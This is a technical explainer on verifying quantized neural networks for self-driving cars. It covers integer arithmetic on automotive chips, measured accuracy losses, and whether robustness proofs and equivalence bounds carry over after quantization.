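# Verifying quantized neural networks on embedded hardware for self-driving vehicles

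## Quantized networks, embedded processors and what verification means

A self-driving vehicle uses neural networks to turn camera and radar data into a description of the road and, in some newer designs, directly into driving decisions. A neural network performs many multiplications and additions, arranged in layers, using constants (the weights) learned from examples during training. Engineers usually train these networks on large computers with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which carry about seven decimal digits. The computer inside the vehicle works with much shorter numbers, often 8-bit integers, which can take only 256 values. Quantization replaces the long numbers with short ones, producing a quantized network that computes nearly the same thing as the original network.

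Formal verification proves mathematically that a program behaves as required on every input in a stated set, including those nobody has tried. Most tools that do this for neural networks analyse an idealized network that computes with real numbers and never rounds. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, warn that a proof about the idealized network guarantees nothing about the quantized one. Anyone verifying a vehicle's network, or judging somebody else's proof, therefore needs to know what arithmetic the vehicle's chip performs.

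### Why vehicles compute with short numbers

An embedded processor is a chip built into a larger machine. In a vehicle, it runs on the vehicle's electrical supply and has to shed its heat in a confined space. Tesla's engineers said the limit for their driving computer was 100 watts, as Cutress reported in *Hot Chips 31 Live Blogs* (2019). The size of a multiplier circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of bits in the numbers it multiplies, so shorter numbers allow smaller circuits that use less energy. Tesla chose 8-bit multiplication for that computer to simplify the design and save power, according to WikiChip Fuse's *Inside Tesla’s Neural Processor In The FSD Chip*. Shorter numbers can also be processed faster. The vision accelerators in DRIVE AGX Thor, NVIDIA's current driving computer, perform up to 2,048 billion multiply-and-add operations a second on 8-bit integers and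 512 billion on 16-bit integers, according to NVIDIA's *DRIVE AGX Developer Kits*.

Fetching the weights from memory can take longer than the arithmetic. NVIDIA (2025) puts Thor's memory bandwidth at 273 gigabytes a second, and some of the language models it lists for its in-vehicle software have about seven billion weights. To produce each word fragment with such a model, the processor has to read nearly all of the weights. At 16 bits per weight, it reads 14 gigabytes, which takes at least 51 milliseconds; at 4 bits, it reads 3.5 gigabytes, which takes about 13 milliseconds. In the time needed to produce ten fragments, a car at 100 km/h travels 14 metres with 16-bit weights and less than 4 metres with 4-bit weights, counting only the time spent reading weights.

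### Number formats in current driving computers

The table lists the number formats that chip makers document for their driving computers. INT8 stands for an 8-bit integer and FP8 for an 8-bit floating-point number, and the other names follow the same pattern. The entries come from NVIDIA's pages, Qualcomm's *Quantization*, Mobileye's *Benchmark Comparison* and Horizon Robotics' *Toolchain Overview*. *Quantization* also covers phones and other devices, but Qualcomm's *Auto Platform Overview* confirms that the same software kit supports the company's automotive chips.

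| Driving computer | Documented formats |
| --- | --- |
| NVIDIA DRIVE AGX Thor | FP32, FP16, FP8, FP4; INT8; INT4 for weights |
| Qualcomm SA8295 to SA8797 | 8-bit fixed point by default; 4-bit weights as an option |
| Mobileye EyeQ6H | INT8 |
| Horizon Robotics Journey 6 | INT8, INT16, FP16 |

A format's name can misstate the precision of a network's weights or its activations (the values that pass from one layer to the next), so a verifier who has only the name may model the wrong network. Qualcomm's *AI hardware cores/accelerators* (2024), which describes a development kit and not a car computer, uses "INT4" for 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations and "INT16" for 8-bit weights with 16-bit activations.

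Short floating-point formats are becoming more common. A floating-point number uses some of its bits for an exponent, so its possible values are closer together near zero and further apart away from it. This gives it a wider range than an integer of the same length, which typically makes language models more accurate, according to Electronic Design's *AI Dev Kit Targets Autonomous Robots and Cars*. Thor's highest advertised speed, 2,000 trillion operations a second, is for 4-bit floating point and is twice its INT8 speed. Horizon's next architecture, intended for the Journey 7 chips, adds full floating-point support, according to Pandaily's *Horizon Robotics Unveils Fourth-Generation BPU Architecture “Riemann,” Delivering a 10× Performance Boost*. Henzinger and colleagues model only integer arithmetic, as do Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural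 Networks*, so their methods apply to the INT8 mode of these computers but not to the 4-bit floating-point mode.

Both papers use Tesla's Hardware 3.0, an 8-bit design from 2019, as their example of quantization in a car. New Teslas carry its successor, AI4, and Elon Musk said in November 2026 that the cars will stay on AI4 while the newer AI5 chip goes to Tesla's humanoid robot, as Faisal reported in *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Is for Optimus, Not Your Car* (2026). Little is public about either chip's arithmetic. Electrek cites only an estimate for AI4, 100 to 150 trillion 8-bit integer operations a second, and ETN's *Joko tämä piiri tekee Teslasta täysautomaattisen* notes that Tesla has not disclosed the precision behind its speed claims for AI5. Even Hardware 3.0 may no longer be limited to 8-bit numbers. According to Electrek, a Tesla patent describes splitting 16-bit numbers into two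 8-bit pieces, processing them separately on that chip and joining the results.

### From real numbers to integers and back

The usual integer scheme links a real number r to an integer q through two constants:

q = Round(r/s + z)

r = s(q − z)

The scale s is the difference between the real numbers that two neighbouring integers represent. The zero point z is the integer that represents the real number 0. An 8-bit integer must lie between 0 and 255, or between −128 and 127 if signed, and clipping replaces any result outside that range with the nearest limit. Horizon Robotics' *Key Concepts* gives the same formula for Journey 6, except that it adds the zero point after rounding. The two versions can differ only when r/s is exactly halfway between two integers, which matters when someone compares a model with a chip bit by bit.

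Qualcomm's documentation works through an example with a scale of 0.00902 and a zero point of 200. The real numbers −1.8, −1.0, 0 and 0.5 become the integers 0, 89, 200 and 255. Converting them back gives −1.8039, −1.0011, 0 and 0.4961, so the largest error is about 0.004, a little under half a step. Rounding alone never causes an error of more than half a step, but clipping can. With the same constants, 0.7 would need the integer 278, so it is clipped to 255 and converts back to 0.4961.

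The choice of scale is a compromise between clipping error and rounding error, because a range wide enough to avoid all clipping makes every step coarser. One of Qualcomm's quantization modes is designed to leave rare extreme values outside the range because the finer steps improve overall accuracy. Clipping therefore happens in a network's normal operation, and a verifier has to model it.

Engineers quantize a network in one of two ways. In post-training quantization, they convert the network without retraining it. They run the trained network on a few representative inputs (the calibration data), record the range of values at each layer, derive the scales and zero points from those ranges, and convert the weights. Horizon Robotics recommends trying this method first because it is quick, but warns that calibration data unlike the real inputs will produce bad scales and low accuracy.

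The alternative is to simulate quantization during training. Engineers insert operations that round and clip values as the chip later will, and training adjusts the weights to compensate. Training follows slopes, and a rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so the software computes the slope as though the rounding were absent. This method takes more time and skill. Mobileye uses both methods for the EyeQ6H. The simulated network still computes in floating point, so a proof about it would not yet cover the integer network. Either method should give the verifier integer weights, scales, zero points and a rounding rule, all of which stay fixed while the vehicle drives.

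### One neuron in integer arithmetic

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the sum. The commonest such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Putting r = s(q − z) in place of every real number in that calculation, and solving for the output integer, gives the rule that Huang and colleagues use:

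y = z_y + (s_w · s_x / s_y) · Σ (w_i − z_w)(x_i − z_x) + b

Here w, x and y are the integers for the weights, inputs and output, each with its own scale and zero point, and b is the bias. The three scales merge into one constant, the combined scale. The result is generally not a whole number, so the chip rounds it. The chip also clips the result and applies ReLU, which on integers means taking the larger of the result and the output's zero point.

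For example, a neuron might have weights 12 and −7, inputs 31 and 18, a combined scale of 0.01, and zero points and a bias of 0. The products are 12 × 31 = 372 and −7 × 18 = −126. The chip adds them to get 246, which it stores in an accumulator, a register wider than 8 bits (32 bits in Tesla's Hardware 3.0). Multiplying by 0.01 gives 2.46, which rounds to 2. Since 2 lies between 0 and 255, clipping and ReLU leave it unchanged, and the next layer receives 2. Converting the value in the wide accumulator back to a short integer is called requantization.

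Suppose the scale is 0.02 for the weights, 0.05 for the inputs and 0.1 for the output, which gives the combined scale of 0.01. The integers then represent weights of 0.24 and −0.14 and inputs of 1.55 and 0.90. The neuron's output would be 0.246 in real arithmetic, but rounding makes the quantized neuron's output represent 0.2.

If the first input rises by one step, from 31 to 32, the accumulator holds 258, which rescales to 2.58 and rounds to 3, so the output jumps from 0.2 to 0.3. In the original neuron, the same change moves the output only from 0.246 to 0.258. Quantization makes the output change in steps instead of smoothly, so a small change in input may have no effect or may move the output by a whole step. A real network has many thousands of these neurons, and each passes its rounding error to the next layer.

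### The verification problem

A specification consists of a condition on inputs and a condition on outputs. Verifying a network means showing that every input which satisfies the first condition leads to an output which satisfies the second. In the notation of Henzinger and colleagues, with φ for the input condition, ψ for the output condition and f for the network, the following must hold for every x:

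φ(x) and f(x) = y together imply ψ(y)

An input that satisfies φ but whose output violates ψ is a counterexample, and a single one refutes the specification.

Henzinger and colleagues argue that f is ambiguous until someone specifies the arithmetic. The same trained weights define one function over the real numbers, a slightly different one in 32-bit floating point and a third in 8-bit integers. Suppose the specification requires the example neuron's output to be at most 0.26 when the first input is between 1.55 and 1.60 and the second is 0.90. The original neuron satisfies this specification because its output never exceeds 0.258 on these inputs. The quantized neuron violates it because when the first input is 1.60, represented by the integer 32, the output represents 0.3.

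Local robustness is the specification that researchers test most often. It concerns a network that sorts images into classes, say types of traffic sign, and one particular image x* whose correct label l* is known. The network is locally robust at x* if it gives the label l* to every image that differs from x* by at most r in each pixel:

for all x: if |x_i − x*_i| ≤ r for every pixel i, then F(x) = l*

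F(x) is the label with the highest output value, and r is the perturbation radius, unrelated to the r in the quantization formula. Testing cannot prove robustness because there are too many possible images to check. For a 28 by 28 pixel greyscale image and a radius of 2 brightness levels, each pixel can take five values, which allows about 10^548 images.

A successful proof of this kind covers only one photograph and images that differ from it by at most two brightness levels per pixel, which is a small part of what a driver would call recognizing a sign. The same sign in fog, at another angle or half behind a branch differs from the photograph by far more than that. Covering those cases requires a different specification, which may not be possible to write.

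### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if every "safe" verdict it gives is true of the model it analyses. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every specification that is true. Soundness matters more for a vehicle, because an unsound tool may certify a network that has a counterexample, while an incomplete one leaves some true specifications undecided. Both properties apply only to the model, so a tool that is sound for networks over the real numbers would correctly pass the original neuron above, but its verdict would be wrong for the chip. Verification is NP-hard, so the time a complete method needs can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and in practice a run often reaches its time limit without an answer.

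Most verifiers rest on one or more of the following methods, whose details for integer networks come later.

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether any values make a logical formula over numbers or bit strings true. In verification, the formula describes a counterexample, which is an allowed input that the network's arithmetic maps to a forbidden output. The specification holds exactly when no values satisfy the formula.

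Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solves systems of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. A neuron's weighted sum is already linear, and extra whole-number variables can express rounding, clipping and ReLU.

Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, a range that contains every value a neuron can take. If the example neuron's inputs each differ by at most one step from 31 and 18, its accumulator stays between 227 and 265 and its output is 2 or 3.

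SMT and MILP can be sound and complete when the encoding matches the network's arithmetic exactly. Bound propagation is sound but incomplete, because the ranges it computes usually include combinations of values that no single input produces, and this excess tends to grow with every layer. It also needs much less computation, so Huang and colleagues run it before their exact solver. Sometimes the ranges are enough to prove the specification, and when they aren't, they still reduce what the solver has to search.

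## Measuring the accuracy lost to quantization

Quantization changed the example neuron's output from 0.246 to 0.2. Many thousands of such shifts could together change the network's answer, so that a vehicle misses a cyclist or plans a path that drifts into the next lane. To check for this, engineers run the original and quantized networks on the same labelled test data and compare the scores. It makes sense to do this before attempting a proof, because the quantized network isn't worth verifying if it no longer detects cyclists.

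### Where the errors come from

Rounding a weight changes it permanently, so the error affects every input. The errors from rounding and clipping activations vary with the input.

These errors then pass from layer to layer. Suppose a layer of the original network computes W·x, where W stands for its weights and x for the values it receives. The same layer of the quantized network computes W′·x′, written here with the real numbers that its integers represent. The two results differ by

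W·x − W′·x′ = (W − W′)·x + W′·(x − x′)

The term (W − W′)·x is the error from rounding this layer's weights. The term W′·(x − x′) is the error from earlier layers, multiplied by this layer's rounded weights. Requantization adds another rounding error to their sum.

Inherited errors can cancel or add up. If both inputs of the example neuron are too high by half a step, or 0.025, its weights of 0.24 and −0.14 reduce the combined error to 0.0025. If one input is too high and the other too low, the error is 0.0095, nearly four times as large. The result depends on the input, so the size of the weights alone isn't enough to predict the loss of accuracy.

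A badly chosen scale can do more damage than any of this. *FQ-PETR* (Yu, Shu and colleagues, 2025) describes a severe case in PETR, a network that locates objects in three dimensions using several cameras. PETR adds image features between −4 and 4 to numbers between about −130 and 130 that encode each pixel's line of sight. A single scale has to cover the sum, so each step is about 1. The image features, which are mostly near zero, are therefore rounded to only three to five distinct integers. The paper estimates that this destroys over 90% of their information.

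Some operations also magnify rounding errors. PETR's attention layers, which set how much weight each part of the image receives, compute exponentials. Yu and colleagues give 5 as a representative step size for the exponentials' inputs. Rounding can then move an input by up to 2.5, half a step, which changes its exponential by a factor of about 12.

### Results for driving networks

The table compares networks that do different jobs. PointPillars finds objects in lidar data, which are distance measurements from a laser scanner. Its results come from *Mixed Precision PointPillars for Efficient 3D Object Detection with TensorRT* (Fuengfusin, Yoneda and Suganuma, 2026). UniAD and VAD turn camera images into a planned path. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of both in simulated traffic. Alpamayo 1.5, a model with 10 billion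 weights, writes out its reasoning before planning a path. *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports the effects of quantizing it.

| Network | Test data | Format | Score before and after | Speed before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointPillars | KITTI | INT8 | mAP 64.64 → 13.12 | 32.9 → 14.8 ms (Jetson Orin) |
| PETR | nuScenes | INT8 | mAP 31.42 → 20.67 | 7.1 → 27.6 frames/s for a redesigned version (RTX 4090) |
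| UniAD | Bench2Drive | INT8 | driving score 38.92 → 29.57 | 22 → 31 frames/s (RTX 4090) |
| VAD | Bench2Drive | INT8 | driving score 34.46 → 28.80 | 58 → 71 frames/s (RTX 4090) |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | NVIDIA driving recordings | 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations, some parts 16-bit | path error 1.563 → 1.573 m | 176 → 151 ms (RTX PRO 6000) |

Mean average precision (mAP) runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. The driving score measures how much of a route the vehicle completes, with deductions for collisions and other violations. Path error is the average distance between the planned path and the one the recorded car took over 6.4 seconds, so lower is better. The Jetson Orin is an embedded computer, and both RTX models are desktop graphics cards.

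After quantization, PointPillars ran more than twice as fast but was too inaccurate to be useful. It scored 37.00 for cars, 1.71 for pedestrians and 0.64 for cyclists, an average of 13.12. Its score for cyclists had been 64.89 before quantization.

Ji and colleagues kept the simulated traffic moving while the network computed, so the driving score includes any benefit from faster reactions. UniAD still lost 24% of its score when quantized, so on this hardware the extra speed didn't make up for the lost precision. The unquantized version scored higher, at 36.13, even when the researchers slowed it to 10 frames a second.

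Quantization increased Alpamayo's path error by only a centimetre. Li and colleagues had kept the part that computes the path in 16-bit floating point because it is the most sensitive to numerical error. The test used 12,000 samples from only 100 recordings. Quantization made the model 14% faster, after other optimizations had already cut its running time from 717 to 176 milliseconds. In simulated driving, the fully optimized model had fewer collisions than the original but spent more time facing the wrong way for its lane. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quantization. On a Jetson Thor, an embedded computer, the optimized model still took 944 milliseconds to plan one path.

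Quantization can change which of two networks is more accurate, so choosing between them by their scores before quantization can select the worse one. *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2026) compares two detectors of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. It reports that INT8 quantization cut the larger detector's mAP from 0.595 to 0.456, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the smaller one's from 0.533 to 0.502.

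### Remedies and their costs

Better calibration is the easiest remedy because it changes only the scales. *Moving Like a Human* (2026) describes a person detector for drones that scored 0.702 in floating point. The INT8 version scored 0.361 with the calibration software's default method, but 0.694 with the same weights and a method that records the smallest and largest values.

More calibration data can help or hurt. Fuengfusin and colleagues set each scale from the largest value in the calibration data, so each added lidar frame can widen the range but never narrow it. With the first layer left at full precision, mAP was 23.82 points higher with four frames than with 4,096. *PTQ4SAM3* (2026) uses a different method on a network that outlines objects in images, and there, going from 8 to 1,024 calibration images raised one accuracy measure from 65.4 to 72.5. Relying on four frames is risky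 in a vehicle because they are unlikely to contain the values that heavy rain or a different lidar would produce, and the network would clip those values.

When a network steers, its errors take the vehicle into situations that are missing from recordings of good driving. *Quantizing in the Loop* (2026) addresses this for robots by recalibrating on the situations that the quantized network gets into. For a car, that would require a simulator or supervised test drives.

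Retraining recovers more accuracy but takes longer. With quantization simulated during training, INT8 PointPillars rose from 13.12 to 58.24, still about six points below the original. PETR recovered to 30.3 after 24 passes through the training data, and 12 more passes brought no improvement. Yu and colleagues did better by redesigning the line-of-sight numbers to stay within about ±30, changing how the attention layers quantize their inputs, and retraining the network. The redesigned PETR scored 31.49 before quantization and 31.46 after. But the redesign changes the network even before quantization, so any earlier proof about the original PETR doesn't apply to the new one.

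Mixed precision keeps the most sensitive layers in a longer format. To find them, Fuengfusin and colleagues quantized one layer of PointPillars at a time and measured the mAP. The first layer, which receives the lidar measurements, was the most sensitive. Keeping it in FP16 raised the mAP to 61.36 without retraining. This did not slow the network on the Jetson Orin, because that layer ran no faster in INT8. Keeping three layers in FP16 raised the mAP to 63.84, but on this chip the network then took 18.40 milliseconds, making it slower and less accurate than an entirely FP16 network, which took 18.27 milliseconds and scored 64.58. The researchers attribute the delay to converting values between formats.

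Ji and colleagues got a similar benefit by quantizing only the parts of UniAD that extract image features. This version scored 36.59 at 28.3 frames a second. Even their "full" quantization left some operations unquantized, including attention over sequences longer than 512 items.

Mixed precision makes verification harder, because the verifier needs a tool that handles integer arithmetic, floating-point arithmetic and the conversions between them. The verifier should also ask for the format of every layer.

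### What an average hides

Suppose the original and quantized networks each give a wrong answer on 3% of 10,000 frames, so accuracy has not fallen. If both make the same 300 mistakes, they never disagree. If their mistakes fall on different frames, they disagree on 600 frames, because quantization introduced 300 mistakes and removed 300 others.

*HiFA4* (2026), a paper on language models, calls these two groups "hurts" and "helps" and gives the relation

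change in accuracy = (helps − hurts) / N

where N is the number of test inputs. In the example, this is (300 − 300) / 10,000 = 0. The 300 new mistakes still matter, because tests of the original network would not have revealed them. The disagreement rate also counts inputs on which both networks are wrong in different ways, which leave accuracy unchanged.

Comparing a detector with its quantized version first requires a definition of disagreement. The two networks could count as disagreeing when only one of them finds an object, or when their boxes for the same object overlap by less than half.

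The individual frames on which the quantized and original networks disagree are worth requesting along with the disagreement rate. *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* (2026) sorted images by how closely the outputs of INT8 and 32-bit classifiers matched. For ResNet-50, a widely used network, the INT8 version was right on 30.1% of the images where the outputs differed most and on 70.8% of the rest. Disagreement therefore helps locate unreliable answers, including some that the original network also got wrong.

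*One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) found that when quantization preserves accuracy, the answers it changes are concentrated among those the network had only weakly favored. This pattern did not hold for conversions that changed a large share of answers. In the four vision models tested, leaving a single type of operation unquantized repaired at most 61% of the changes, so engineers can't count on tracing them all to one type of operation.

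Evaluations should report results by object class, as PointPillars shows, and by distance. A distant pedestrian covers few pixels, and *Enabling Fully Integer-Only Inference for Lightweight Detection Transformers* (2026) reports a much larger accuracy loss on aerial images, where objects are small, than on ordinary photographs. An average dominated by large, nearby cars would hide a similar loss on distant pedestrians.

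Accuracy loss also needs to be measured separately for different lighting and weather conditions. In *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (2026), severe image corruption lowered a full-precision classifier's accuracy by 28.7 points and a 3-bit version's by 48.4 points. The effect is less predictable at 8 bits. *CrowdCC* (2026), which tested networks that count people in crowds, found that INT8 reduced the damage from corruption in 60 comparisons and increased it in 44. A manufacturer therefore can't infer performance at night from a daytime test and a general rule about INT8.

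Changes in confidence matter because a vehicle's software may discard detections below a set threshold. If the threshold is 0.50 and quantization lowers a cyclist's score from 0.52 to 0.48, the software discards the detection even though "cyclist" is still the network's best guess. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites research on language models in which 4-bit quantization reduced confidence most where it was already low. If driving networks behave similarly, the objects most likely to be lost are those that the original network barely detected. Counting the detections that cross the threshold in each direction would measure this effect.

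All accuracy figures should be measured on the vehicle's own chip, because *Is INT8 Portable?* (2026) found that the same INT8 network with the same scales produced different outputs on different embedded and automotive processors.

### Rare errors and probabilistic certificates

Even detailed test results can miss errors that are rare enough. In *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap*, Kushner, McCleeary and Brain (2026) found that quantization errors in image classifiers were rare, hard to predict and "very significant" when they occurred. Their three-page paper reports work in progress and gives no error rates. The finished experiments cover only networks trained on a version of Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The findings support looking beyond averages, but a manufacturer can't use them to estimate how often a driving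 network will fail.

If two networks agree on all of 10,000 independently chosen frames, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at the 95% confidence level, or about 11 disagreements an hour at ten frames a second. Successive frames from one drive resemble each other, so 10,000 such frames would justify even less confidence.

Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, offer a guarantee that lies between a test and a proof. Their method compares an original network f with a compressed network f′, for inputs x drawn at random from a region around a chosen input. It guarantees that

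P(|f(x) − f′(x)| ≤ ε) ≥ γ

Here P means probability, ε is the largest acceptable difference and γ is the required probability, for example 99.99%.

SimCert doesn't estimate this probability by sampling. It follows the difference between the networks from layer to layer, much as in the equation above, and obtains two linear functions of the input that enclose the output difference. Assuming a distribution for the inputs, it calculates the mean and variance of each function. It then applies Bernstein's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity Z can exceed its mean by t or more:

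P(Z − mean ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t² / (2σ² + 2Mt/3))

The variance is σ², and M is the greatest possible distance of Z from its mean. A compressed network usually stays close to the original, so the variance is small and the limit is tighter than one that ignores variance.

The paper's worked example has a single input x, spread evenly between −1 and 1. The output difference lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40, and the tolerance is 0.5. SimCert guarantees that the difference stays within tolerance with a probability of at least 23.6%, compared with 13.9% for an older method. These bounds exceed the tolerance only when x is below −0.556, so the true probability is at least 77.8%, and SimCert's guarantee is correct but very cautious. This direct calculation is easy for one input but difficult for the thousands of inputs in an image.

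A proof of similarity covers every input in the region. A 99.99% certificate allows one in 10,000 inputs to exceed the tolerance and doesn't identify which, but it can cover a larger region. Researchers tested this on an image classifier with 5% of its neurons removed, not on a quantized network. The certified perturbation radius was 0.372, compared with 0.310 for a worst-case method.

The probability also depends on the assumed inputs. SimCert treats input values as independent, but neighbouring pixels in a camera image tend to change together, and an attacker would choose the worst image. SimCert's equations account for changes to the weights but not for rounding or clipping activations. As published, the certificate could therefore apply to a network with quantized weights, but not to the full integer network that the vehicle runs.

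## Whether a proof about the original network still holds after quantization

Engineers can't assume that a proof about the original network still holds after quantization. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) showed in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* that quantization can make a robust network vulnerable or a vulnerable network robust, and that one more bit can reverse the result again. The proof does carry over if it allows for an error at least as large as a proven bound on the quantization error. Engineers can then avoid a second, harder verification, since tools for networks over the real numbers are more mature than tools for integer networks.

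### Why more bits don't always help

Giacobbe and colleagues use a format with a fixed number of fractional bits, the binary digits after the point. With F fractional bits, the scale is 1/2^F and the zero point is 0, so three fractional bits give multiples of 1/8.

Rounding 5/16, or 0.3125, to the nearest multiple of 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8 gives 1/2 with one fractional bit, 1/4 with two and 3/8 with three. (5/16 is halfway between 1/4 and 3/8, and the paper rounds it up.) If a network's answer depends on whether this number exceeds 0.3, the one-bit and three-bit versions agree with the original and the two-bit version doesn't. Each extra bit halves the largest possible rounding error, but the number may still be rounded up or down.

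The paper's example network has seven neurons: one input, a chain of four hidden neurons and two outputs. The chain computes the same number for every input, and the last step turns that number into the first output. The quantized versions round towards zero after each multiplication.

| Step | Original | 3 fractional bits | 2 fractional bits | 1 fractional bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start with a bias of 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
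| Multiply by 3/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Subtract from 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Multiply by 3/2 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Multiply by 8 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The second output copies the input, and the larger output decides the class. Suppose the input is 3/2 and may change by up to 1, so it lies between 1/2 and 5/2. The original network always gives the first class, because its first output is 3, which is more than 5/2. The three-bit and one-bit networks also always give the first class. In the two-bit network the first output is 2, so an input of 5/2 changes the class. The paper calls such a counterexample an attack.

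One fractional bit is enough to represent every weight in this network exactly, so all the error comes from rounding activations. The one-bit network rounds 3/4 down to 1/2 before the subtraction, so it subtracts too little and the result is too high. The two-bit network's only rounding error comes after the subtraction, so its output is too low.

Quantization can also make the same network robust where the original is not. If the input is 9/2 and may change by up to 2, the correct output is the second class, and only the two-bit version is robust. The original and the other two quantized versions misclassify 5/2, and only the one-bit version also misclassifies 7/2.

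### How often the real-number verdict was wrong

Giacobbe and colleagues tested how often this happens in a trained classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The classifier has 890 neurons, 784 of which only hold the pixels. They quantized it to between 6 and 10 bits and checked local robustness on 300 images, with a perturbation radius of 1 for 200 of them and 2 for the rest. An SMT solver checked the exact integer arithmetic of each quantized version, and Reluplex, a verifier for networks over the real numbers, checked the original.

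At least one check ran out of time on 56 images. The last two columns of the table cover the other 244.

| Bits | Median solving time per image | Original robust, quantized not | Quantized robust, original not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 18 min | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 1 h 29 min | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 3 h 41 min | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 5 h 34 min | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 8 h 58 min | 0.4% | 0.4% |

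The original network was robust on 223 of the 244 images. The 8-bit network wasn't robust on 7 of those, so about one proof in 32 didn't carry over. That rate comes from one small network, so it is weak evidence about a driving network, but it is far too high to ignore. Engineers would still like to reuse proofs because checking an 8-bit network exactly is slow. The check of one with only 106 computing neurons took nearly four hours for a typical image.

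The 25% at 6 bits probably reflects lost accuracy more than vulnerability to attacks. On the same images, the 6-bit network classified 73.4% correctly and was robust on 69.7%, which suggests that the researchers counted an image as not robust if the network misclassified it before any perturbation. If so, at least 52 of the 61 failed proofs concern images that the 6-bit network already got wrong, which an ordinary accuracy test would have shown.

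However, accuracy tests can miss some effects of quantization. Some images were robust in the 7-bit network but not in the 9-bit and 10-bit networks, as in the seven-neuron example. Giacobbe and colleagues also trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores and computed the most that changing only a student's gender could change the prediction. This maximum rose from 15 points at 10 bits to 22 points at 6 bits, while the average test error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6.

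Like proofs, counterexamples may not carry over to the quantized network. Of the attacks that Reluplex found on the original network, 10% failed on the 8-bit version and 20% on the 10-bit version, though each percentage is based on about 20 images. Checking a counterexample takes one run of the quantized network, so there is no reason to skip it. Searching for attacks directly on the quantized network is also quick, but a standard search method found none for about 10% of the images on which the 7-bit network wasn't robust.

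Huang and colleagues, who used a more realistic quantization scheme, also found that quantization lowered accuracy but didn't always lower robustness. A manufacturer therefore can't assume a fixed loss of robustness, and has to bound the effect of quantization on each network.

### Equivalence within a tolerance

SimCert's certificate lets a small share of inputs exceed the tolerance. A stricter property, δ-equivalence, lets none exceed it. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Verification for δ-Equivalence of Neural Network Quantization*, define it for an original network f and its quantized version f′, whose output integers they first convert back to real numbers. The two networks are locally δ-equivalent around an input x* if

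for all x: if |x_i − x*_i| ≤ r for every input value i, then |f_k(x) − f′_k(x)| < δ for every output k

Both networks receive the same input x, which the quantized network rounds to integers before its first layer. The paper's own checker, EQEV, distributes the verification problem across a computing cluster.

Global δ-equivalence is the same property with a perturbation radius large enough to cover every possible input, which for 8-bit pixels means r = 255. It would be more useful to a manufacturer because it covers every frame a camera can produce. But it also covers images of pure noise, on which the two networks may differ widely without affecting driving.

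Equivalence alone doesn't show that a network is right, but it can be combined with a proof about the original network's winning margin, the difference between its highest and second-highest outputs. If the networks are δ-equivalent on a region and the original gives class c with a margin of at least 2δ throughout that region, the quantized network also gives class c throughout it.

To see why, take any other class j. Quantization lowers the winning output by less than δ and raises the rival by less than δ:

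f′_c(x) > f_c(x) − δ

f′_j(x) < f_j(x) + δ

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

f′_c(x) − f′_j(x) > f_c(x) − f_j(x) − 2δ ≥ 0

so class c still has the highest output.

Suppose δ is 1 and, for some image, the original network's outputs are 7.2 for "stop sign", 4.9 for "yield" and 3.1 for "speed limit". The margin is 2.3. After quantization, "stop sign" is at least 6.2 and "yield" is at most 5.9, so the answer can't change. If the output for "stop sign" were 6.5, the margin would be 1.6. The quantized outputs could then be 5.6 for "stop sign" and 5.8 for "yield", so the rule no longer guarantees the answer. The answer may still stay the same, because the two errors may never be that large on the same image.

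The margin has to be at least 2δ for every input in the region, but an ordinary robustness proof shows only that it stays above zero. The engineers therefore have to rerun the real-number verifier with a stronger specification, f_c(x) − f_j(x) ≥ 2δ for every rival j, although they may not need to if the verifier used bound propagation and recorded a lower bound on the margin. They can reuse that bound for several quantized versions of the same network, as long as each version has its own proof of δ.

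The rule is simpler when the output is a measurement. If a planned path must stay less than 0.50 metres from the centre of the lane and δ is 0.05 metres, proving that the original network's path stays within 0.45 metres is enough. Similarly, with the detection threshold of 0.50 described earlier, the original network's score for a cyclist must be at least 0.55.

Near a boundary between two classes, the original network's margin approaches zero and no positive δ is small enough. Engineers can then choose a smaller region or check directly whether the two networks always give the same class. *CEG4N* (2022) calls this property top-1 equivalence. If it holds throughout the region, a robustness proof for the original network also holds for the quantized one. It can hold where the margin rule fails, because the outputs may differ by any amount that doesn't change the top class. However, it doesn't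 limit how much quantization can change a detection score or a distance.

### Proving how far the outputs can differ

Computing the range of each network's output separately and subtracting can overestimate δ, because this method doesn't account for both networks processing the same input. If the original output ranges from 2 to 8 and the quantized output is always exactly 0.1 higher, subtracting the ranges gives a difference anywhere between −5.9 and 6.1.

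*QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) avoids much of this excess by directly computing a range for the difference between each neuron's original and quantized values, and carrying that range through the network. In a layer's weighted sums, the difference comes from the two sources described earlier, the layer's rounded weights and the error inherited from previous layers. Rounding the sum then widens the range by up to half a step in each direction.

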